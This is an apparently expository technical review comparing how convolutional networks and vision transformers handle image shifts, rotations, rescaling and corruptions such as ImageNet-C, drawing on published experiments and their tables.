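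A network may use absolute position even when the task doesn't require it. In another experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert trained small CNNs to decide whether a red square was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, the squares were always near the top for one class and near the bottom for the other. CNNs with zero padding scored 99.8% on test images with the same arrangement but 8.4% when the heights were swapped, because they had mostly learned height instead of colour order. CNNs with padding extended so that every filter weight passes over every pixel scored 89.7% on both tests.

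Older CNNs have a more direct source of position information in their final layers. VGG-16 ends with fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each location in the last feature map, so it applies different weights to a dog's nose at the top left than to one in the centre. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás et al., 2026) replaced these layers with an average over all locations and one small output layer. On a 160-class subset of ImageNet, with shifts of up to 50 pixels, this lowered the average relative loss from 0.09 to 0.05. ResNets already end with such an average, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

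### Patch grids and position embeddings

A vision transformer subsamples in its first step, when it cuts the image into patches on a fixed grid. With patches of four values, the signal from the example above becomes (0 0 2 6) and (2 0 0 0). Shifting the signal by one step gives (0 0 0 2) and (6 2 0 0), which are both new patches. Shifting it by four steps, with values that leave on the right re-entering on the left, gives the original patches in swapped order.

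Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* that when shifts wrap around in this way, shifting an image along one axis can produce only L different sets of patches of length L, ignoring their order. For 16 by 16 patches, there are 16 possibilities along each axis, or 256 in all.

A standard ViT's output changes even when the image shifts by exactly one patch (16 pixels), because the contents of each patch stay the same but are paired with a different position embedding. Some later transformers encode only the distances between patches, which a whole-patch shift doesn't change. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that these relative embeddings can't help with smaller shifts, because those change the contents of the patches.

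Swin's attention windows form a second grid, so shifting the image by anything other than a whole number of windows changes which patches can exchange information. Its patch merging adds more subsampling because it is equivalent to a strided convolution, as Rojas-Gomez and colleagues show.

If the patch grid matters, a transformer's errors should rise and fall as the image moves across the grid. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested DINOv2, a transformer that Meta trained without labels. They moved a 224-pixel crop across a slightly larger photograph, one pixel at a time, and plotted the probability that DINOv2 gave to the correct label. The probability oscillated clearly for photographs of a black widow spider, a water bottle and a Yorkshire terrier. They attribute this to the model's non-overlapping patches. The examples support that explanation, but they are a few selected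 photographs and the period of the oscillation was not measured, so they don't establish that sensitivity repeats at exactly the patch size.

CNNs show a similar pattern. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that their modified VGG-16 was still sensitive to shifts, and that its sensitivity varied periodically with the size of the shift. They attribute this to pooling, because the pooling windows realign with the original ones whenever the shift is a multiple of the window size.

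### Fixed shifts, rotations and scales

Convolution offers no comparable guarantee for rotation or rescaling. A filter that responds to a horizontal edge responds weakly once the edge is vertical, and a filter that matches an eye seven pixels wide won't match one three pixels wide. Transformers have no built-in invariance to rotation or rescaling either, so both kinds of network have to learn it from their training images.

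*Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) measured the effect of these transformations on two ResNets and two ViTs, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Each test applied the same setting to every photograph. The two smaller models had almost the same accuracy on the unaltered photographs, as did the two larger ones, so the accuracy drops can be compared directly within each pair.

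| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-152 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 76.1 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 78.1 |
| **Drop in points** | | | | |
| Shift right by 10% of width | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shift right by 25% of width | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Rotation by 10° | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Rotation by 45° | 15.3 | 16.7 | 12.4 | 13.2 |
| Shrinking to half size | 16.6 | 17.7 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
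| Enlarging to 1.5 times | 4.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Flipping upside down | 24.6 | 29.6 | 24.2 | 27.4 |

ResNets and ViTs lose almost the same accuracy under shifts. The ResNets do slightly better under rotation and shrinking, and the ViTs do better under enlargement. Model size matters about as much as model family. At a 45-degree rotation, the two ResNets differ by 2.9 points, twice the gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Maheshwari took the ResNets and the ViTs from different software repositories, so differences in training recipe could explain gaps this small.

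The results for flips suggest that a classifier's response to a transformation depends heavily on its training images. Mirroring the photographs left to right lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, whereas turning them upside down lowered it by at least 24. Developers routinely include mirrored photographs in training, but upside-down ones are rare in both ImageNet and ordinary augmentation.

Some loss of accuracy under large transformations is unavoidable. A shift by half the width removes half the photograph, and it lowered each model's accuracy by 27 to 29 points. Shrinking a photograph to a fifth of its size removes most of the detail that distinguishes dog breeds, and all four models fell below 9% accuracy. No classifier could be fully invariant to these changes and still use all the information in the original.

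Accuracy falls much less at fixed settings than in the search by Engstrom and colleagues, where the worst rotation and shift removed more than half of a ResNet-50's accuracy. Even with one random rotation and shift per photograph, their model scored about 63%, while Maheshwari's ResNet-50 scored 69.4% with every photograph at 25 degrees. Their score was lower even though they drew angles from the whole range up to 30 degrees. They combined rotation with shifts and used a different checkpoint, either of which could explain the difference, and neither result is a general property of ResNet-50.

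### Small shifts change labels more than accuracy

In *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) tested whether transformers handle small camera movements worse than CNNs. They fine-tuned four CNNs and two transformers (ViT-L and Swin-L), all pre-trained on ImageNet, with the same settings to recognise car models or dog breeds. To imitate a camera movement, they resized each test photograph so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, then moved a 224-pixel crop by up to 16 pixels horizontally and vertically. The crop stays within the photograph, so real background fills its edges instead of black borders.

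All six models lost only a little accuracy. For dog breeds, Kim and colleagues also used the four CNNs to fit a trend line that predicts accuracy after a 16-pixel shift from accuracy on the central crop. ViT-L's accuracy was on or slightly above the line. They concluded that a trained ViT has "sufficient translation invariance". A line through four points is a rough standard, and the models' pre-training still differed, but Maheshwari's results for small shifts also show no disadvantage for ViTs.

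Shifman and Weiss moved crops in the same way and reached a much less reassuring conclusion. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the labelled object stays in view in every crop. They measured how often a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label, and how often it changed the nearest neighbour, which is the photograph whose features are most similar to the test photograph's, out of 1,300 photographs of the same class. The second test is relevant to people who use a backbone's features for image search or as the input to another model.

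The table gives the percentage of photographs whose output changed, for a random one-pixel shift and for the worst one:

| Model | Label, random | Label, worst | Neighbour, random | Neighbour, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 24.0 | 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 3.9 | 10.2 | 16.9 | 40.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1 | 5.7 | 13.7 | 34.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

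The paper's headline claim, that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of images in models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, refers to the last column. The nearest neighbour is a sensitive test because if two photographs of the same class are almost equally close to the test photograph, a tiny change in the features can reverse their order. In one example, DINOv2's nearest neighbour alternated between four photographs as the crop moved, and all of them resembled the test photograph of a baby with a lens cap. This matters to someone who needs repeatable search results. However, a random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's predicted label on only 2.4% of the photographs, so the headline claim doesn't mean that the model misunderstood 40% of them.

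ResNet-50's 5.5% is close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss measured for the PyTorch checkpoint in a similar test six years earlier. Sundaramoorthi and Wang quote 30% from Azulay and Weiss, presumably for a different test or different networks. The result of a one-pixel shift is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the tester moved the image.

Neither scale nor architecture explains the ranking of the models. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion image-caption pairs, but its labels changed as often as those of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Shifman and Weiss assigned OpenCLIP's labels by comparing images with similar photographs instead of using a trained output layer, which may have made the labels less stable. ConvNeXt-L, a CNN trained only on ImageNet, was slightly more stable than DINOv2 on all four measures, though the 0.3-point gap in the first column amounts to about three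 photographs. Newer backbones such as Meta's DINOv3 and Google's SigLIP 2 were trained differently, so the figures for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP are a poor guide to their behavior.

The two conclusions are compatible because Kim and colleagues measured average accuracy, whereas Shifman and Weiss measured consistency. A crop slightly to the left is as good a photograph as the central one, so there is no reason for a classifier to make more mistakes on it, though the mistakes can be different.

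A shift can change many more labels than the drop in accuracy suggests, because losses and gains can almost cancel. In Maheshwari's test of ResNet-50, a shift of 2% of the width, or between four and five pixels on a 224-pixel image, lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. In Shifman and Weiss's test of the same model, a random shift of up to five pixels changed 7.6% of labels. If every changed label had gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right, a 0.2-point drop would mean that about 3.9% of photographs became wrong and 3.7% became right. This is a rough estimate, because the tests used different photographs and some labels probably changed from one wrong answer to another.

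These changes hardly matter to someone who labels a large photo collection once. They matter more for video, where the label may change from frame to frame as the camera shakes, and for systems where someone can choose the crop. Shifman and Weiss could change ResNet-50's label on 30% of photographs, and DINOv2's on 16%, by choosing the worst shift of up to nine pixels for each photograph.

### Anti-aliasing in CNNs

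In 2019 Richard Zhang proposed BlurPool, a layer that blurs the feature map before each subsampling step, as in the blurring example above. Kayhan and van Gemert retested it on 200 ImageNet classes, training each network from scratch. They shifted each test photograph diagonally by two random distances of up to 64 pixels and counted how often the network gave both shifted copies the same label.

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
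|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| With BlurPool | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| With extended padding | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| With both | 90.0% | 92.8% |

BlurPool and extended padding each raised agreement, and using both raised it more, which fits the view that aliasing and padding are separate causes of disagreement. They also raised accuracy on the shifted photographs. But for ResNet-50, using both removed only about a quarter of the disagreements. Replacing a standard ResNet-18 with a standard ResNet-50 raised agreement slightly more than adding both changes to ResNet-18 did.

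### Cyclic and realistic shifts

Later designs achieve perfect or nearly perfect consistency, but only for cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The shifted image contains the same pixels as the original, so a network can in principle give exactly the same output.

Moving the camera brings new pixels into the image. Suppose the example signal 0 0 2 6 2 0 0 0 moves one step to the right and a bright object with a response of 5 enters from the left. The result is 5 0 0 2 6 2 0 0, and the average of all eight values rises from 1.25 to 1.875. This change comes from the new input rather than from aliasing, since nothing has been subsampled, and a proof that assumes pixels are only rearranged no longer applies. A one-pixel shift replaces only one column of a 224-pixel-wide image, but convolution and attention spread its effect to the rest of the feature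 map.

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues redesigned four transformers to be exactly consistent under cyclic shifts. Their version of Swin scores the patches produced by every possible offset of the patch grid and keeps the highest-scoring offset, instead of using a fixed grid. A cyclic shift produces the same candidates in a different order, so the network selects the same patches. It chooses its attention windows and merges its patches by the same principle.

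| ImageNet consistency | Cyclic shifts | Realistic shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T, standard | 86.7% | 92.4% |
| Swin-T, redesigned | 99.98% | 93.2% |
| MViTv2-T, standard | 90.0% | 93.9% |
| MViTv2-T, redesigned | 100% | 94.1% |

The redesign added 13.3 points to Swin's consistency under cyclic shifts but only 0.8 under realistic ones. The gain was probably smaller under realistic shifts in part because new pixels at the border alter the scores used to choose the grid offset. If two offsets have nearly equal scores, the network can switch from one to the other, which changes every patch in the image. The standard Swin was also more consistent under realistic shifts than under cyclic ones. Cyclic shifts create an artificial seam where opposite edges of the photograph meet, so they can make an ordinary network look less stable than it would be with a moving camera.

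A design that removes aliasing throughout the network seems to carry over better to realistic shifts. Shifman and Weiss also tested AFC, a version of ConvNeXt-T whose output is provably unaffected by cyclic shifts. Under the worst realistic one-pixel shift, AFC's label changed on 2.7% of photographs, compared with 10.2% for the ordinary ConvNeXt-T, so the guarantee for cyclic shifts didn't fully extend to realistic ones.

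Michaeli and Soudry extended this approach to transformers. They started from XCiT, whose attention compares feature channels with each other instead of comparing patches. Let K(n, i) and Q(n, j) be the values of two channels at position n. The attention weights depend on sums of the form

Σₙ K(n, i) Q(n, j)

over all positions. If the image shifts cyclically, both channels move together, so the sum contains the same terms and the weights don't change. Ordinary attention has no such property for shifts smaller than a patch.

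Michaeli and Soudry also removed the position embeddings and replaced the single step that cuts the image into patches with several smaller subsampling steps, each preceded by a filter that removes detail too fine for the next grid. To apply a nonlinear function, the network first enlarges the feature map, then filters and shrinks the result.

They compared the new network with the original XCiT-Small and with a version that chooses its sampling grid adaptively, as the redesigned Swin does. The last row covers all 169 combinations of horizontal and vertical cyclic shifts of up to six pixels.

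| | Original | Adaptive grid | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | 91.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Consistency, half-pixel shifts | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Worst-case accuracy, whole-pixel shifts | 70.9% | 81.3% | 81.3% |

The half-pixel results matter because real cameras rarely move by a whole number of pixels. An adaptive grid can select from existing pixel positions, but a half-pixel shift creates values that weren't in the original image.

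Under crop shifts of up to six pixels, the alias-free network was more robust than the other two XCiT versions and public checkpoints of CvT, Swin and ViT-Base. ViT-Base lost the most accuracy. But when Michaeli and Soudry shifted the photographs by fractions of a pixel, ViT-Base did better than the original XCiT, Swin and CvT. A ranking of architectures by shift robustness can therefore depend on whether the test uses whole-pixel or fractional shifts. The alias-free network also took much longer to train, at 487 hours on eight graphics processors compared with 69 for the original XCiT.

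Shifman and Weiss propose a method that needs no retraining and works with any classifier. It scores every possible smaller crop of the image, using a fixed formula that depends only on the pixels inside the crop, and passes the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. If the image shifts slightly, that crop is usually still there with the same score, so the classifier receives exactly the same pixels. Even a random filter works as the formula, as long as it is the same for every image, because the formula doesn't need to find the object.

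The method fails only if the winning crop leaves the image or a newly entered crop beats it. For an image n pixels wide, a crop k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the probability that any shift changes the output is at most

1 − [(n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ)]²

if the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere. With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is 9%. In practice the classifier often gives the same label to a different crop. With random-filter scoring, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label on 1.3% of photographs instead of 6.6%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7% because the classifier saw less of each photograph. The benefit shrinks as shifts grow, since more crops enter and leave the image. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the worst case changed the label on 10.1% of photographs, compared with 15.8% for DINOv2 alone.

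## Are vision transformers more robust to image corruptions than convolutional networks?

Vision transformers misclassify fewer corrupted photographs than ResNets of similar size, but CNNs designed since 2022 do about as well as transformers. Much of the gap researchers first reported came from training recipes and design details that also work in CNNs.

Early studies often compared ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million parameters (learned weights), with ResNet-50, a CNN with about 25 million. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei et al., 2021) pointed out that the networks also differed in training data, augmentation and number of epochs (passes through the training images). A lower error for ViT-B could therefore come from its size or training as easily as from its architecture.

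### Matching size and clean accuracy

Bai and colleagues replaced ViT-B with DeiT-S, a small ViT with about 22 million parameters that can be trained on ImageNet alone. They trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 for 100 epochs each. Clean accuracy was almost identical, at 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50, but on ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, DeiT-S scored 48.0 and ResNet-50 scored 57.9.

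The scores labelled mCE appear to be plain average error rates, not divided by AlexNet's errors as is usual. ResNet-50's mCE on the AlexNet scale is 76.7, whereas the ordinary ResNet-50 tested by Taori and colleagues misclassified 58.4% of the corrupted images. If the scores are plain error rates, DeiT-S correctly classified about ten more of every hundred corrupted images.

The training recipes still differed. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the traditional optimiser, with no augmentation beyond the basics. DeiT-S used a newer optimiser, AdamW, a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve, and three kinds of augmentation. RandAugment applies random distortions such as shearing and automatic contrast adjustment, Mixup blends two photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another. Bai and colleagues then gave ResNet-50 these ingredients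 in different combinations:

| Network and recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | Average error on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9 | 57.9 |
| With cosine schedule | 77.4 | 56.9 |
| With cosine schedule and AdamW | 76.4 | 59.3 |
| With cosine schedule, RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7 | 52.3 |
| With cosine schedule, RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7 | 56.3 |
| With cosine schedule, Mixup and CutMix | 77.1 | 55.1 |
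| With cosine schedule and all three augmentations | 76.4 | 54.0 |
| With the full DeiT-S recipe | 76.3 | 55.6 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 48.0 |

The best ResNet training recipe removed 5.6 points of the 9.9-point gap, more than half, and left 4.3 unexplained. Bai and colleagues concluded that the recipe isn't the key to the gap, but these figures support only the weaker claim that it doesn't explain all of it. They chose that recipe by its results on the robustness benchmarks, including ImageNet-C, which if anything favours the ResNet. The full DeiT-S recipe removed only 2.3 points, because AdamW suits ResNet-50 poorly.

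One hundred epochs is a normal training schedule for a ResNet but a short one for a transformer. In a second round, Bai and colleagues trained both networks for 300 epochs with DeiT's default recipe. The average error on ImageNet-C fell to 50.3% for ResNet-50 and 42.8% for DeiT-S. But DeiT-S was also more accurate on clean images (79.9% against 78.1%), so they called this comparison unfair and replaced ResNet-50 with ResNet-101, which scored 80.2% on clean images. ResNet-101's error on ImageNet-C was 45.8%, three points above that of DeiT-S. A larger pair showed a similar gap, with errors of 40.8% for ResNet-200 and 38.0% for DeiT-B.

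Bai and colleagues also used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities, to separate the effects of training and architecture. A ResNet-50 taught by DeiT-S had an average error of 54.2%, barely better than the 55.6% of a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe and no teacher. A DeiT-S taught by ResNet-50 reached 49.3%, far better than its teacher. They read this as a sign that the robustness lies in the transformer architecture. But a student learns its teacher's answers only on the training images, so it may never learn how the teacher handles noise or fog.

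They also joined the early layers of a ResNet-18 to a small transformer. The hybrid did better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, and on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures in photographs. They credited self-attention for the improvement. But a transformer block has other components too, including its own arrangement of normalisation and activation layers, so adding a whole block can't show which part helped.

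### Which parts of a transformer help?

In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) added individual transformer features to CNNs. They started from four variants of ResNet with depth-wise convolutions, which filter each feature channel separately and so need less computation. The variants differ in where the depth-wise layer sits and how many channels it handles. They trained all four with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe and kept their computation close to DeiT-S's, at about 4.6 billion operations per image.

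Before any further change, the four CNNs matched DeiT-S in computation, training recipe and accuracy on clean images (79.6% to 80.0%, against 79.8% for DeiT-S). Their average errors on ImageNet-C were still higher, at 47.7% to 50.1%, compared with 42.8% for DeiT-S.

Wang and colleagues then tested three changes:

1. **Patches.** A ResNet normally begins with overlapping 7 by 7 filters. The modified networks begin by cutting the image into separate patches, as a ViT does.
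2. **Larger kernels.** Filters of 7 by 7 or 11 by 11 replace the 3 by 3 filters inside the network, so each position draws on a wider area, as it does with self-attention.
3. **Fewer activation and normalisation layers.** A ResNet block has three of each, and the modified block has one of each.

The table gives the range of effects across the four CNNs. Wang and colleagues show the effect of kernel size by itself only in a graph, so the kernel row compares networks that have one activation and one normalisation layer per block, before and after their kernels are enlarged.

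| Change | Error on ImageNet-C (points) | Clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 patches | −0.4 to +1.1 | −0.1 to +0.3 |
| 8 by 8 patches | −2.8 to −1.6 | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| 16 by 16 patches | −5.8 to −4.0 | −2.1 to −1.2 |
| Fewer activation and normalisation layers | −2.9 to −0.7 | −0.3 to +0.9 |
| Larger kernels, added to the previous row | −4.1 to −0.3 | +0.4 to +1.0 |
| All three, with 16 by 16 patches | −7.8 to −5.6 | −1.0 to +0.3 |

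Large patches improved robustness most, but they were the only change that consistently lowered clean accuracy. The 8 by 8 patches gave about half that robustness gain with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Larger kernels and fewer layers usually improved both robustness and clean accuracy, so combining all the changes recovered most of the clean accuracy lost to the patches.

Removing layers helps only if the right ones remain. In one of the four CNNs, keeping the wrong activation layer lowered clean accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8% and raised the error on ImageNet-C from 47.9% to 65.0%. Wang and colleagues tried each position and found that, in all four designs, the best activation layer to keep was the one after the convolution that increases the number of channels. They chose the positions using the same benchmarks that they report, so the benefit may be slightly smaller on new corruptions.

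The cause of the patch effect is less clear. Part of it may be simple averaging. If each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the average of n pixels has noise of only

σ / √n

A filter that averages a 16 by 16 patch would reduce the noise to σ/16, compared with σ/7 for a ResNet's first filter and σ/4 for a 4 by 4 patch. This order matches the results, including the slightly worse scores of most networks with 4 by 4 patches. But learned filters don't simply average, and Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Averaging can't explain the whole effect either, because 16 by 16 patches also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, by 1.1 to 3.0 points.

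A coarse grid alone doesn't make a network as robust as 16 by 16 patches do. Wang and colleagues also tried four successive 3 by 3 convolutions, each with a stride of two, which shrink the image by the same factor of 16 in smaller steps. These networks kept more accuracy on clean images than the patch versions, but their errors on ImageNet-C were 46.2% to 49.0%, against 42.9% to 44.3% with patches.

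### CNNs that match DeiT-S

With all three changes, the first of the four CNNs had an error of 42.3% on ImageNet-C, compared with 42.8% for DeiT-S. A half-point difference could easily come from the random starting weights, so Wang and colleagues trained each modified CNN three times. The four CNNs' average errors were 41.7%, 41.9%, 41.2% and 41.8%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points. Wang and colleagues give only one figure for DeiT-S, so the safest reading is that the CNNs match it and may be about a point better.

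The effects of the three changes don't simply add up. One CNN did better without the larger kernels (40.7% against 41.6%), and another did better when it kept all its activation and normalisation layers (41.1% against 42.1%). These results come from single training runs, but they suggest that no single change is indispensable.

These results show that a network can reach the corruption robustness of DeiT-S without self-attention. Self-attention may still contribute to robustness within DeiT-S, since two designs can reach the same error rate in different ways. Wang and colleagues added transformer features to CNNs but never removed attention from a transformer.

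Transformers also differ among themselves in robustness. Wang and colleagues compared Swin-T with ConvNeXt-T, which each need 4.5 billion operations per image, and found average ImageNet-C errors of 48.4% for Swin-T and 41.6% for ConvNeXt-T. Swin-T also did 5.6 points worse than DeiT-S, despite higher clean accuracy (81.4% against 79.8%). Comparing ResNet-50 only with Swin-T would have shown a much smaller advantage for transformers.

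Among models the size of DeiT-B, three of the four redesigned CNNs had lower errors (35.1% to 35.6%) than the transformer (37.9%), and the fourth had a higher error (38.8%). Wang and colleagues trained these larger CNNs with ConvNeXt's recipe, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with DeiT-S.

### Should both networks use the same recipe?

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) object to making training recipes similar when this lowers one network's performance. They particularly criticise the 100-epoch test because it shortened DeiT's training and removed some of its augmentation and regularisation. A practitioner would not deploy the weakened DeiT-S, so its errors help little in choosing a model.

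The objection to that choice is valid, but DeiT-S still had the lower error when Bai and colleagues repeated their test with DeiT's full 300-epoch recipe. The ResNets were also trained with that recipe, and they might have done better with one developed for them.

Pinto and colleagues instead left each network's standard recipe alone and compared public checkpoints of ConvNeXt, Swin, ViT and BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets. Nearly all of their tests used checkpoints pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet dataset. They found "no clear winner" between CNNs and transformers. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, with 196 and 195 million parameters, make the closest pair:

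| Test set | ConvNeXt-L accuracy (%) | Swin-L accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 76.8 | 76.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.1 | 48.9 |

None of these sets applies a controlled corruption, so we can't infer from the tie whether ConvNeXt and Swin respond equally to blur or noise. Much of the case for "no clear winner" also concerns other abilities, such as how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Confidence was best calibrated in ViT on clean images and in Swin-L on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

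Advocates of transformers had suggested that self-attention finds more robust features because it compares all parts of an image. Pinto and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this, using images made from two halves, a handwritten digit and a small colour photograph. In training, either half was enough to determine the label, but in the test images one half was replaced at random. With a random photograph, nearly every network stayed above 99% accuracy. With a random digit, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. Only ViT-L/16 deviated slightly, with 95.7% for a random photograph and 52.8% for a random digit. CNNs and transformers had both learned the easy digit and ignored the photograph, because training doesn't force a network to use the whole image even when self-attention gives it access.

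### What has to match

To isolate the effect of architecture, a comparison has to control for at least the number of parameters, computation, accuracy on uncorrupted images, pre-training data, input resolution and training recipe. No experiment can match all of these exactly, because changing one often changes another.

Two models can have almost the same number of parameters but need very different amounts of computation. Pinto and colleagues give the example of ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16, two versions of the same transformer that use patches 32 and 16 pixels wide. They have 307 and 305 million parameters, but halving the patch width quadruples the number of patches and raises computation from about 15 to 61 billion operations. A user with limited memory may care about parameters, and one who needs fast answers may care about computation, so a test that matches models on only one of these can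 lead the other user to choose the wrong model.

ResNet-101 matches DeiT-S on clean accuracy but has about twice as many parameters. ResNet-50 matches DeiT-S on parameters but, with the same 300-epoch recipe, scores 1.8 points lower on clean images. On ImageNet-C, DeiT-S's error is 7.5 points lower than ResNet-50's, which is the gain from using DeiT-S at a fixed number of parameters. Its error is 3.0 points lower than ResNet-101's, so that much of the gain goes beyond clean accuracy. Linear interpolation between the two ResNets gives an ImageNet-C error of 46.4% at DeiT-S's clean accuracy, 3.6 points above DeiT-S's actual error.

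Clean accuracy and training recipe can conflict badly, as the benchmark *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) shows. *Robust ART* trained 49 architectures for 100 epochs each, with a cosine schedule and basic augmentation. It used SGD for the CNNs and AdamW for the transformers, because transformers fail to train with SGD. CNNs took the top five places on ImageNet-C, and the paper concluded that CNNs are more robust than transformers to natural noise, the opposite of what Bai and colleagues had found.

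The basic training recipe works poorly for transformers. ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, but its accuracy on clean images was 66.7%, almost ten points below ResNet-50's 76.3%. On ImageNet-C, ViT-B/16 scored 30.0% and ResNet-50 scored 41.4%. These figures also appear to be plain average accuracies. Corruption lowered accuracy by about 37 points for ViT-B/16 and about 35 for ResNet-50, so most of the difference on corrupted images was already present on clean ones. When Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with a recipe designed for transformers, its clean accuracy rose to 75.1% and its ImageNet-C score rose to 41.5%, level with ResNet-50.

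**Pre-training data and architecture.** The same extra images can help one network far more than another. In the same benchmark, pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 41.4% to 42.7% for ResNet-50 and from 29.9% to 50.2% for ViT-B/16. The transformer was less accurate than the CNN without the extra images but more accurate with them, although both networks had the same data in each comparison. A claim about which is more robust therefore needs to state the amount of training data.

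**Resolution and computation.** A higher input resolution gives a network more detail but requires more computation. Going from 224×224 to 320×320 pixels roughly doubles the number of pixels. When Wang and colleagues did this on ImageNet-A, DeiT-S improved from 19.9% to 23.6% and one of their redesigned CNNs improved from 11.8% to 22.3%, which reduced DeiT-S's lead from 8.1 points to 1.3. They suspect that ImageNet-A contains smaller objects, which benefit more from extra pixels.

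Preprocessing can matter as much as architecture. For the same checkpoint of the smallest BiT network, Pinto and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 74.0% with the standard preprocessing and 80.1% with an alternative. The alternative also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 11.0% to 26.9%, but lowered it on ImageNet-Sketch from 27.3% to 24.7%.

The next table shows how the result on ImageNet-C depends on what the experiment leaves unequal.

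| Networks and training | Main difference besides architecture | Lower error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, own recipes, 100 epochs | Recipe | DeiT-S by 9.9 points |
| ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, DeiT recipe, 300 epochs | Clean accuracy | DeiT-S by 7.5 |
| ResNet-101 and DeiT-S, DeiT recipe, 300 epochs | Number of parameters | DeiT-S by 3.0 |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, basic recipe | Size and clean accuracy | ResNet-50 by 11.4 |
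| ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K pre-training | Size | ViT-B/16 by 7.5 |

Training every network with the same recipe can still favour some of them. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the AdamW optimizer usually made ResNets less robust, but it raised the ImageNet-C score of MobileNetV3, a small CNN for phones, from 30.2% to 36.5%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised ViT-B/16's score from 29.9% to 40.5% but had no clear effect on CNNs.

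A fairer alternative is to tune each network's training recipe separately, with the same number of trial runs. Researchers could choose the recipes using the four additional corruption types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for tuning, then compare the networks once on the main 15. This would take a lot of computation, since every trial means training a network on more than a million photographs.

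### Using public checkpoints instead

Comparing existing checkpoints takes much less compute than training new models. Liu and colleagues used existing checkpoints for most of their 55 models, partly because the fixed recipe of Tang and colleagues had produced weak networks. They also reached a different conclusion, finding that transformers did better than most CNNs across their natural and synthetic test sets, but that ConvNeXt matched the best transformers.

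Their tables allow some close comparisons. The mCE values here use the AlexNet scale, so they aren't comparable with the average errors above.

| Networks | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet training only** | | | |
| ResNet-50 / ViT-B | 24 / 83 | 75.9 / 75.8 | 76.7 / 65.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S / Swin-S | 48 / 47 | 83.2 / 83.2 | 49.5 / 54.9 |
| **ImageNet-21K pre-training** | | | |
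| ConvNeXt-B / ViT-B | 84 / 83 | 85.8 / 84.6 | 40.4 / 42.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L / ViT-L | 189 / 290 | 86.6 / 85.8 | 36.3 / 34.7 |

Neither vision transformers nor CNNs are consistently more robust across the four pairs of models compared. ViT-B is more robust than a ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy, but ConvNeXt-S, a CNN, is more robust than Swin-S, a transformer with the same clean accuracy and nearly the same size. With extra pre-training data, the CNN is more robust in the third pair and the transformer is more robust in the fourth.

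Regression can use all the checkpoints at once. A simple version has the form

score = a + b × clean accuracy + c × transformer + remaining error

where "transformer" is 1 for a transformer and 0 for a CNN. The coefficient c then estimates the advantage of transformers at a given clean accuracy. A fuller model would add terms for size, data and resolution.

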